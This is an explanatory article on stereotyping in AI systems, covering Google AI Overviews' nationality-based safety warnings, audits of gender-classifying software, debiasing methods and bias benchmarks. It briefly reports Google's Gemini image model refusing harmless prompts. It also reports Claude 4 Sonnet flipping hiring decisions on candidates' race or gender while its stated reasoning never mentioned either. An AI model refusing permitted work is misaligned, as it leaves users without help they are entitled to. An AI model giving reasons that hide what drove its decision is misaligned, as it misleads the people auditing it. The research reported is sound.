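AI Overviews are short texts that appear above Google's ordinary search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages that the search engine finds. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026), Tangermann and Christian followed up a Reddit user's post on 20 August and got the same kind of result. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if in danger. The answer included a caveat that being alone with someone is a concern only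 if the user feels threatened, then repeated the advice to call for help. A search about an Indian also brought up advice to leave the area. For a Briton, the advice was to offer tea and remark on the weather, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

Religion had a similar effect. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the information-retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026) reports reproducing an alarming answer to that query but getting nothing comparable for "christian" or "hindu". Other users did report warnings about other religions.

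The story reached France on 23 August, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the first answer was that a woman alone with an Italian should enjoy the Italian charm, but listen to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. When the comedian changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the answer already gave the numbers for the police and for emergency text messages. Both answers mentioned safety, but the one about an Algerian emphasised it much more.

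There were exceptions. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) mentions a search about a Haitian that returned the sensible reply that a person's origin makes no difference.

Google replied on X on 20 August that such results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. In the version of the reply quoted by Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, Google added that results vary a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". The answers then changed, but not all at once. Shopifreaks reports that answers to nationality searches became neutral after Futurism, the site that employs Tangermann and Christian, contacted Google. Yet the French video appeared three days after Google's reply. Hajdari notes that by 26 August HuffPost was getting generic answers or requests for context.

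Google may have taken longer to fix searches in Russian. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) ("With a Belarusian, relax; with an Avar, look for the police") reported that Google suggested ways to spend time with a Belarusian but advised finding a crowded place when alone with an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people of the Caucasus. Life.ru is a state-funded tabloid, and nobody else seems to have confirmed the result. If the report is right, Google had fixed particular queries or languages and left the underlying tendency in place.

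### Guesses about the cause

Several journalists and a researcher reproduced the warnings, and Google accepted that they were wrong. The cause is much less certain.

Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks. This fits the fact that a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning after the nationality searches had turned neutral. It can't be the whole explanation, because the search about the Briton also contained "alone".

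The model may have learned to associate some groups with danger. Saliou put similar prompts to the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones, to varying degrees, and treated Roma people as dangerous. Imperatrice (2026) also repeated the experiment with several models in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*. Three companies with separate models probably didn't make the same mistake independently, so shared web text is a likely source. But ChatGPT and Claude responded this way only when Saliou turned the statement into a direct question. A chatbot's answer is also weak evidence about a search feature that works from web pages.

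The web pages that AI Overviews draw on are another possible source of bias. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* reports that Google blamed a website when a different AI Overview treated Black and white people differently in July 2026. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* audited 2,100 citations in AI Overviews and found that 29% led to sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and Facebook.

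Chance also played some part. Mitra thinks the answers almost certainly depended on the user's place and time, and perhaps on random sampling from the model's possible outputs. Common Sense Media asked AI Overviews the same history question repeatedly and got materially different answers 43% of the time. Suppose Google's system had ignored nationality and issued a warning in a random 30% of searches. A user who tried ten nationalities once each would still have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰) of seeing at least one warning and at least one answer without a warning, and could post screenshots of the two that seemed to show unequal treatment by nationality.

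Chance alone would not explain why the warnings fell mainly on Africans, South Asians and Muslims. But people tend to share screenshots that fit a pattern, so the published examples may make the pattern look more consistent than it was. Running each search a hundred times from the same place, in random order, would have shown how large the difference was. Google could also have run the model without the web pages to see whether the warnings persisted. Outsiders can't run that test, and the answers have since changed.

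Whatever the cause, the system predicted danger from a group label alone, which is stereotyping. None of the published answers said that Africans or Algerians are dangerous by nature, so they are not evidence of an openly essentialist claim. The mistake also matters for users who are in danger. Someone who types "I'm alone with" may be frightened, and advice about tea does not help a woman who is afraid of a British man and needs the emergency number.

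### Software that sorts faces by gender

The companies that sold gender classification had a longer public record of errors. *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made the most errors on darker-skinned women, with a highest error rate of 34.7%, slightly below the figure Gebru later gave. Random guessing between two genders would be wrong 50% of the time.

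In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested new versions of the companies' products on the same portraits and added two companies that the first audit had left out.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
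| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved a great deal, while the two companies audited for the first time had error rates close to those the first three had before. This suggests that public criticism led the named companies to improve but did not lead other vendors to do the same. Both audits used the same portraits, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

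In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) ran 2,450 Instagram photographs through four commercial services that classify gender. People had posted the photographs under seven gender hashtags, and the sample included 350 for each. On average, the services gave the matching label to 98.3% of the photographs tagged as women, 97.6% of those tagged as men, 87.3% of those tagged as trans women and 70.5% of those tagged as trans men. The rate was zero for people who tagged themselves agender, genderqueer or nonbinary. Better training data can't fix these errors because the services' only labels were male and female.

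The figures for trans men and women are hard to generalise because people who post under a hashtag like #transman are self-selected, and some may have posted pictures from early in their transition. The figure for all trans men could be higher or lower.

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people about being misgendered by software for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*. Their attitudes to gender recognition software were overwhelmingly negative. Many doubted that software could ever recognise something as subjective as gender, and they worried about privacy and about what others would do with the result. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they identify harms that accuracy figures don't measure.

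### Labels that are true and still biased

An image-labelling service can also treat women and men differently even when all its labels are correct. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, ran photographs of members of the US Congress through one such service, Google Cloud Vision. It gave pictures of women about three times as many labels about physical appearance as pictures of men. The service might label a congressman's portrait "official" or "businessperson" and a congresswoman's "smile" or "chin".

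An image has far more accurate labels than any service returns, so the service's selection can carry a stereotype even when no label is false. For example, "chin" and "official" are accurate for both congresswomen and congressmen, but a service can return "chin" for the women and "official" for the men. An audit that only checked each label for accuracy would miss this. Members of Congress are a good group for testing this because the women and men hold the same job and pose for similar official portraits.

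### Vendors withdraw, and Europe regulates

In February 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its Cloud Vision service, on the grounds that nobody can infer gender from appearance. IBM left the general facial recognition business that June. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that guessed gender, age and emotion, citing the risk of stereotyping and unfair denial of services. Existing customers had until the middle of 2023 to stop using them. Amazon kept its gender labels but warned in the documentation that they reflect physical appearance, not gender identity.

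These withdrawals ended some products, but general-purpose models that accept pictures will often still classify the people in them if asked. Mucher and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label race for their study of image generators.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to categorise individuals and infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Nobody may sell a classifier like Wang and Kosinski's in the EU for use on individuals. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which allows auditors to check whether a dataset contains enough Black faces. It also exempts some categorisation in law enforcement.

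Gender is not on the list. A separate part of the Act classes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk, so a provider may sell such a system but must manage its risks and document how it works. It is debatable whether this covers gender classifiers. Sex is a protected characteristic in European discrimination law, but the Act's preamble refers to the sensitive categories in data protection law, which do not include sex. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

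The ban applies only to biometric data. It doesn't cover a hiring model that marks down an applicant for writing in African American English, because that model works from text, but ordinary discrimination law might.

### Tickle v Giggle

An Australian court has heard a case involving software of this kind. Giggle for Girls was a women-only social app. To join, a user uploaded a selfie, and facial analysis software from Kairos, one of the companies in the second audit, checked whether it showed a woman. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, joined in February 2021 after the software accepted her picture. Later that year Giggle's founder, Sall Grover, removed her from the app.

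In *Tickle v Giggle* (2024), Justice Robert Bromwich of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle because of her gender identity. In effect, the app had required users to look like cisgender women, which disadvantaged transgender women. The judge rejected the claim of direct discrimination because the evidence did not show that Grover knew Tickle was transgender when removing her. He awarded Tickle 10,000 Australian dollars. Three judges heard Giggle's appeal in August 2025.

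Giggle had argued that sex is fixed at birth, but Bromwich held that in ordinary modern usage it is changeable. The dispute between essentialist and other accounts of sex was therefore a legal issue in the case, and settling it did not require any finding about the software's accuracy. The software had let Tickle in, but a person looking at her picture shut her out. The case is therefore poor evidence that facial software misgenders transgender women, but good evidence of what can happen when a business makes looking like a woman a condition of entry. Better software wouldn't help, because the judge objected to the condition itself. A cisgender woman with a masculine face could also fail the check.

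### What incident reports leave out

Cases like Google's and Giggle's come to light because someone noticed, complained and found an audience, so they give little idea of how often such failures happen. To calculate a rate for the Google incident, outsiders would need to know how many times the failure occurred and how many times it could have occurred, and they know neither. Nobody has published how many people searched for "alone with an Algerian" before the video, and the number must have jumped afterwards as curious users tried it. Screenshots of the warning would look the same whether it appeared in 1% of searches or all of them.

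Collections of incidents have the same problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor called *AIM* that automatically searches news coverage for harm involving AI. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so even the direction of the trend depends on the measure used. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts such reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This is a reasonable way to study journalists' attention, but a theme's share could rise because of more failures, more reporters on the subject or fewer competing stories.

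The AI Incident Database, which groups press reports by event, lists 35 reports for the 2024 controversy over Gemini, when Google's image generator inaccurately depicted people in historical scenes as racially diverse. It lists 27 for a 2013 entry on racist and sexist advertisements selected by Google's AdSense service. These counts don't show which failure did more harm, because the press is more likely to report failures that make a funny or infuriating screenshot. A model that ranks women slightly lower in ten thousand hiring decisions produces no such screenshot, and the people it harms don't know that it happened.

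### Generics and essentialist belief

Finding out how stereotyped output affects the people who see it takes an experiment, because incidents and product audits don't show this. Researchers have to expose one group to the output, keep it from another, and compare the two afterwards. Psychologists have done this with generics for more than a decade.

Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*, invented a kind of people called Zarpies, who varied in race, age and sex so that nothing visible marked them as a group. Four-year-olds went through a picture book about Zarpies. They all saw the same pictures, but some heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard sentences about one individual, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs".

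The researchers then tested for essentialism by asking, for example, whether a child born to Zarpies but raised by other people would still turn out like a Zarpie. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers if they had heard generics. In a third study, the researchers led some parents to believe that Zarpies were a distinct and essentially different kind. These parents used more generics than other parents did when they looked through the book with their children. Parents could therefore pass on essentialist beliefs through generics without stating them.

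This is strong evidence of cause because the researchers assigned people to the sentences at random. The experiment is both elegant and limited because nobody has any earlier belief about Zarpies. A few sentences can therefore have a large influence, whereas every adult has heard about women and men all their life.

Some researchers also doubt that hearing generics is enough to make people essentialize a group. Noyes and Keil (2019) argue in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences* that people who hear a generic conclude that the group is a meaningful kind, about which one can learn things that hold for its members, but not necessarily that an inner nature makes the members alike. "Judges wear robes" marks judges as a kind, but hardly anyone thinks that judges wear robes because of their inner nature. Many questions in studies of essentialism can't distinguish the two beliefs, since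 either could lead a person to expect the next Zarpie (a member of an invented group) to fear ladybugs.

Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) tested other wordings in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but Not Essentializing, for Novel Social Kinds*. People who heard generics extended a trait to more of the group's members, as did people who heard wording that implied a high proportion. Neither wording made people more essentialist. This contradicts the 2012 result, and differences in the questions or the invented groups may explain why. Saul, a philosopher, had already argued in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (2017) that the case against generics was weaker than its supporters believed.

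The disagreement matters to developers considering a rule against bare generics, such as "women are nurturing", in a language model's output. If Rhodes and colleagues are right, the rule would do some good, because readers could learn essentialism from research summaries that turn quantified findings into generics. If Hoicka and colleagues are right, changing the sentence to "most women are nurturing" would make little difference, because readers would generalise just as much. Both sides could accept that an answer that mentions circumstances, such as who does the childcare and why, tells readers something different about causes than either sentence does.

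### How pictures change expectations

Experiments with images have come closer to real products, because many used search engine results. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) showed people image results with different shares of women, then asked them to estimate the real percentage of women in the job. On average, the pictures accounted for about 7% of a person's later estimate. If someone believed that 30% of the people in a job were women and then saw results with 60% women, their estimate would rise to roughly 32% (0.93 × 30 + 0.07 × 60). That is a small change from one page of pictures, and the study doesn't show whether the effect accumulates over many pages.

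In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed participants image search results for obscure occupations such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a cutter of gems). Participants who saw mostly men were more likely to expect a man in the job, and to choose one when asked whom to hire, than those who saw a more even mixture. As with the Zarpies, an unfamiliar subject meant that participants had few existing beliefs to affect the results. But people are easier to influence about jobs they don't know, so the effect may be weaker for familiar ones.

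*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared text with more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, covering 3,495 social categories, mostly occupations and roles. Gender associations were stronger in the images than in the text, for both female-typed and male-typed categories. Women were also underrepresented in the images compared with the text, public opinion and US census data.

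Several hundred Americans then looked up occupations on Google. Some searched for pictures and others for written descriptions, while a control group searched for unrelated things. Afterwards, those who had searched for pictures associated the jobs more strongly with one gender. They also showed more bias on an implicit association test, and some of that bias remained three days later. The comparison between pictures and text is especially useful because both groups had been thinking about the same jobs. Pictures show an engineer as a man or a woman, whereas a description of the work can leave gender unspecified.

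These studies used images that people had made and a search engine had found. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested images generated by a model. They had Stable Diffusion draw financial managers, and about 85% of the images showed white men. Participants picked the likeliest financial manager from photographs of six people who differed in race and gender, both before and after viewing such images. They chose the white man about 32% of the time before and 38% after. There was no such rise among participants who viewed abstract patterns instead.

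This may be the most direct evidence that a model's stereotyped pictures make people's judgements more stereotyped. But the participants made their second choice soon after the first and may have guessed the pictures' purpose. The six-point shift also occurred in a laboratory and may not carry over to hiring, where an employer has a résumé and a reason to choose well.

### Who is harmed by which errors

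Fairness measures normally count every error of the same kind equally. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Being Harmed by Which Errors in What Ways* (2024), Angelina Wang, Xuechunzi Bai, Solon Barocas and Su Lin Blodgett tested whether people experience those errors as equal. They used image search, where a system might wrongly return a picture of a woman for a household object because it links the object with women. It might also wrongly return a picture of a man, or make the mistake with an object that nobody associates with either gender.

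In surveys, people did not see every gendered error as a stereotype, nor did they find all the stereotyped ones equally harmful. The researchers then randomly assigned people to see errors that reinforced a gender stereotype, violated one or were unrelated to any. The reinforcing errors made people feel worse, especially women. Some errors that violated a stereotype upset men more, possibly because they saw them as a threat to their masculinity.

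Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour hardly changed. This is compatible with the findings of Guilbeault and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Participants who looked up jobs on Google saw many pictures of people doing each job and then answered questions about those jobs. Participants in the study of errors saw mistakes about objects, which offer little reason to revise an opinion about women. People may readily learn from pictures what kind of person does a job without changing their general views of men and women.

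A developer who tried to minimise harm by following only reports of distress would remove pictures that make some men uncomfortable, even though some of those pictures weaken stereotypes. Wang and colleagues conclude that felt harm can't be the only guide to what needs fixing. But felt harm is still a harm in itself, and people suffer it immediately. An Algerian who reads that a stranger should have the police number ready has reason to object whether or not the stranger believes it.

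### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to show that a model's output makes people more essentialist. The experiments on generics used sentences that researchers wrote, and the experiments on pictures mainly measured who people expected to find in a job. Someone can come to expect a financial manager to be male without becoming more essentialist, because they may attribute that entirely to how banks recruit.

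An experiment could fill the gap by adapting the Zarpie design. Participants would ask a chatbot about an invented group and receive answers that use generics, give percentages, or explain the group's behavior by its circumstances. The researchers would measure separately how natural and how uniform the group seemed, since Haslam and colleagues found that these beliefs vary independently. They would also show other participants the same sentences attributed to a person, to test whether it matters that the source is a chatbot.

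Repeating this with women, or with a real ethnic group, would be harder. A short conversation adds very little to what an adult has already heard, so finding no effect after ten minutes wouldn't rule one out after years of daily use. Researchers would have to follow people for months and get the developer's help to vary what the chatbots wrote. They would also need to decide beforehand whether it is ethical to give anyone the stereotyped version.

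## Trials of methods for removing stereotypes

Developers can try to remove a stereotype from a model by changing its training data, its internal numbers or its instructions. Most published methods reduce the bias that their designers measured. They differ in whether they also reduce the stereotype in other tasks, and in whether the model can still treat groups differently when the facts justify it.

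### Removing a gender direction from embeddings

An early method treats gender as a direction among a model's embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took embeddings trained on Google News and compared ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he". The differences within the pairs mostly pointed the same way, which gave the researchers a gender direction, g. To neutralise a word w that should have no gender, such as "nurse", they subtracted its component along g and rescaled the result to length 1:

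w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that g is (1, 0), with women on the positive side. Let "she" be (0.8, 0.6), "he" (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" (0.6, 0.8). "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Its component along g is 0.6. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.6 with both pronouns.

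The method worked well by its designers' own measure. Online workers judged 19% of 150 analogies from the original embeddings to be stereotyped, compared with 6% of those from the altered embeddings. The original embeddings completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the altered ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

The two-dimensional example makes the method look better than it is. "Engineer" at (−0.6, 0.8) would also end up at (0, 1), leaving nothing to separate the two jobs. The real embeddings had 300 numbers per word, so removing one direction left plenty of other information that could still separate the jobs.

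*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that word embeddings altered to reduce gender bias still held much information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most strongly tied to each gender in the original embeddings and used a program to sort their altered embeddings into two clusters, without giving it any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original genders 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Another team had trained embeddings from scratch to keep gender in a single number that developers could drop. For those embeddings, the clusters matched 85.6% of the time and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

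Removing the component of each word's vector along the gender direction meant that "nurse" no longer lay closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lay close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Across 327 occupations, the gender component had an average size of 0.08. For two typical jobs, it contributes only about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, to their similarity, so removing it barely changes which jobs are neighbours. A program that screens résumés could still learn to prefer words that appear mostly on men's résumés. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about such indirect links, and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but they had no good way to measure how many of the links remained.

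Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered isn't a stereotype, though. Their most gendered words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" for women and "rookie" and "training camp" for men. A program can tell those apart by topic, and no method could prevent that without destroying the words' meanings.

### Changing the examples or the rewards

Developers can also change the training data. They can balance a collection, for example by including equal numbers of men and women in pictures captioned "nurse". Or they can add a copy of every sentence with "he" and "she" swapped. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses continue with "she" and the other 10 with "he", adding the copies gives 100 sentences with each pronoun, and a well-trained model will give each pronoun a probability of 0.5.

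That model would not learn that most nurses are women, and its training text would include false sentences such as "he gave birth to twins." The copies still place "nurse" near "caregiver," so the groupings that Gonen and Goldberg found would probably remain. Race is harder to handle this way, because exchanging "Black" and "white" in a history of segregation produces falsehoods, and no word list can turn one dialect into another. Balancing the numbers of male and female nurses doesn't help much if the data show the men holding clipboards and the women holding patients' hands. Both methods are also expensive to test on a large model, because each test requires retraining it.

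Preference tuning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model. It has clearly worked on direct questions, but not on word associations or on patterns across many stories, which raters never see. Developers could show raters a hundred stories from the same prompt and reward variety across the whole set. This would target those patterns directly, but each judgement would cost much more.

### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

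The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it also worked with prompts more like a real employer's.

Researchers gave models real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompts gave no details about the employer, the four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's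 details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points.

The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, which is still discrimination. Törnberg's results for Black names went in the same direction. The diversity language on Meta's careers page was one possible cause, but the gaps persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed it.

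Their alternative was to edit the model's internal representations while it ran. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, v, for every token. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about each group, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They then set every list to the midpoint between the groups:

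v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint along u. If texts about one group average 3 along this direction and texts about the other average 1, then b is 2. A résumé that registers 2.7 moves to 2, and so does one that registers 1.4. Simply setting the component to zero, as in the older method for embeddings, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because zero can lie far from the values a model normally works with.

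The edit usually reduced gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The directions came from short synthetic texts, yet they worked on real résumés. They also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. Two models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge after the edit, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points.

This is the best result of any method here for a decision in which race and gender should play no part. Gonen and Goldberg's warning still applies, because some information about race may remain elsewhere in the model. But Karvonen and Marks measured decisions, which matter more to an applicant than whether a researcher can recover a grouping. The study covered only Black and white men and women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The edit also might not help Claire Morgan, the applicant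 with a career break, if a model marks down everyone who has taken one.

Instructions can also fail when a model has to match a proportion. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, told five models to follow the real racial distribution of each disease and avoid stereotypes when inventing patients. All five deviated significantly from the real distribution for all ten diseases. A model that writes one case at a time can't balance it against the other 99 cases. Ordinary software could instead pick each patient's race at random according to the published figures, and the model would write only the case.

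In a second task, Xing and Gouliev connected DeepSeek V3 to a web search and a database of real cases with experts' diagnoses. The average difference between racial groups in where the model ranked diagnoses fell from 0.26 places to 0.16. Because the database supplied expert answers, this is better evidence that looking up answers helps than that the method removes a stereotype.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

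Having a model write out its reasoning might make its answers less stereotyped, or more so. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, published in February 2026, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones gave Bai and colleagues' word association test to four families of models, with and without reasoning. They ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes. A score of 1 means fully stereotyped answers, and 0 means no pattern.

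| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The Claude result is the clearest because it comes from one model with its reasoning switched on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them.

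Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social meaning. "Cause" is neutral in itself but tends to appear near bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear near good ones. Models linked "cause" with unpleasant terms and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce these links. So reasoning doesn't generally weaken a model's associations. More likely, it lets some models recognise a sensitive topic and apply what they learned in preference tuning. Consistent with this, reasoning reduced the links most for race and guilt, an obvious stereotype, and least for skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses.

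Reasoning looks less helpful in other tests. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on BBQ, the test in which many questions have no answer in the text. On those questions, the largest reasoning model was right 91.7% of the time, against 98.7% for its counterpart. On questions that did have an answer, it was right 95.4% of the time, against 89.7%. Reasoning models may simply be more likely to give a definite answer, which helps only when there is one. The paired models also differ in their training, so reasoning isn't necessarily the cause.

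When Luo and colleagues cut the reasoning short in two of the models, average accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. These models had learned to depend on that step, so the drop doesn't show that reasoning reduces bias in general. Annotators reviewed 300 examples of faulty reasoning and found that 85% used a stereotype as the main justification and 74% contained invented or irrelevant details. Prompting the model to check its first attempt for those two faults reduced bias without lowering accuracy.

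These results are compatible with the skewed demographics of the patients that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generated. A model can detect a stereotype more easily in a word association test, where the stereotype is explicit, than in a request for a patient with lupus, which isn't obviously about race.

In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, asking commercial models for reasons eliminated the racial gap in their decisions when the prompt included details about Meta. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who audits only the stated reasons would miss the bias.

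### When groups should get different answers

These methods all aim to make a model treat groups alike. Google pursued a similar goal without regard to context in its Gemini app. In February 2024, the app drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added people who weren't white to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup (2024) reported. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

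In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

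Showing a variety of people was a sensible response to image generators that draw nearly every engineer as a man. A request for "someone walking a dog" leaves the person's race open, so a range of people is a good answer. A request for German soldiers in 1943 leaves it much less open, as does a prompt that names a race. Raghavan accepted that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

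Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that much fairness research mistakenly treats ignoring group differences as fair. They found that 32 of 37 earlier bias tests for language models rewarded models for doing so. They built a benchmark to measure *difference awareness*, the ability to treat groups differently when a relevant fact or value justifies it, and the same otherwise. It has 16,000 questions, split evenly across eight scenarios, and the right answer depends on the group in half of them.

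Four scenarios concern facts. One question is which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four scenarios concern values, such as the question of who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

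The benchmark produces two scores, difference awareness and *contextual awareness*. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they should be treated alike. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6. Its contextual awareness, which measures how well it limits distinctions to the questions that call for them, is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing gives one third on both.

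GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular bias tests but rarely above 0.75 on this benchmark. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce bias on three of the larger models, and nearly every combination lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to look for differences made them report differences where there were none.

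The scenarios about values are more open to dispute. In one, the correct answer favours extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into jobs where they are underrepresented, so a model that opposes affirmative action on principle would fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold other values, and they advise users to choose the scenarios they accept rather than average scores across the eight. The factual scenarios don't have this problem, and instructions against bias often made answers to them worse too.

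### Asking first whether the group matters

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue instead that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on a simple rule of equal treatment, because it is difficult to decide whether a difference matters and what follows from it.

Zhang and colleagues' method has two stages. The prompt first describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: equal liberty for everyone, and arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. The model decides which one applies, answering only "liberty" or "difference", and then answers the original question. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with four others, using ten models and the four scenarios about values. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and scenario.

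That score counts only the questions where groups differ. The paper's detailed results also cover the other questions, and these results are more mixed when averaged over the ten models.

| Scenario | Difference awareness, direct → two-stage | Accuracy on all questions, direct → two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% → 52% | 29% → 40% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% → 53% | 60% → 72% |
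| Affirmative action | 57% → 85% | 55% → 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% → 54% | 65% → 64% |

On affirmative action, the models recognised many more real differences, but new mistakes offset this gain. GPT-5.6 Luna largely switched from a rule of equal treatment to one of unequal treatment, choosing "difference" for 96.7% of the questions when only half called for it.

The results in the first two scenarios look like real progress, but probably not for the proposed reason. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first-stage answers with the opposite of the correct ones. This should have ruined the results if the method works by getting the first step right, but average accuracy fell only to 39% for harmful assumptions and 70% for offensive phrases. The first step did matter for affirmative action, where models reached 77% when given the correct label but were poor at finding it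 themselves.

The researchers found some evidence for their account inside seven open models, where certain neurons (individual units in the network) responded to one principle more than the other. When the models answered directly, the equal-treatment neurons were more active in over 70% of cases in six of the seven. This supports the idea of a default rule, but it doesn't show that the models abandon that rule in the right cases.

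### Correct answers with essentialist reasons

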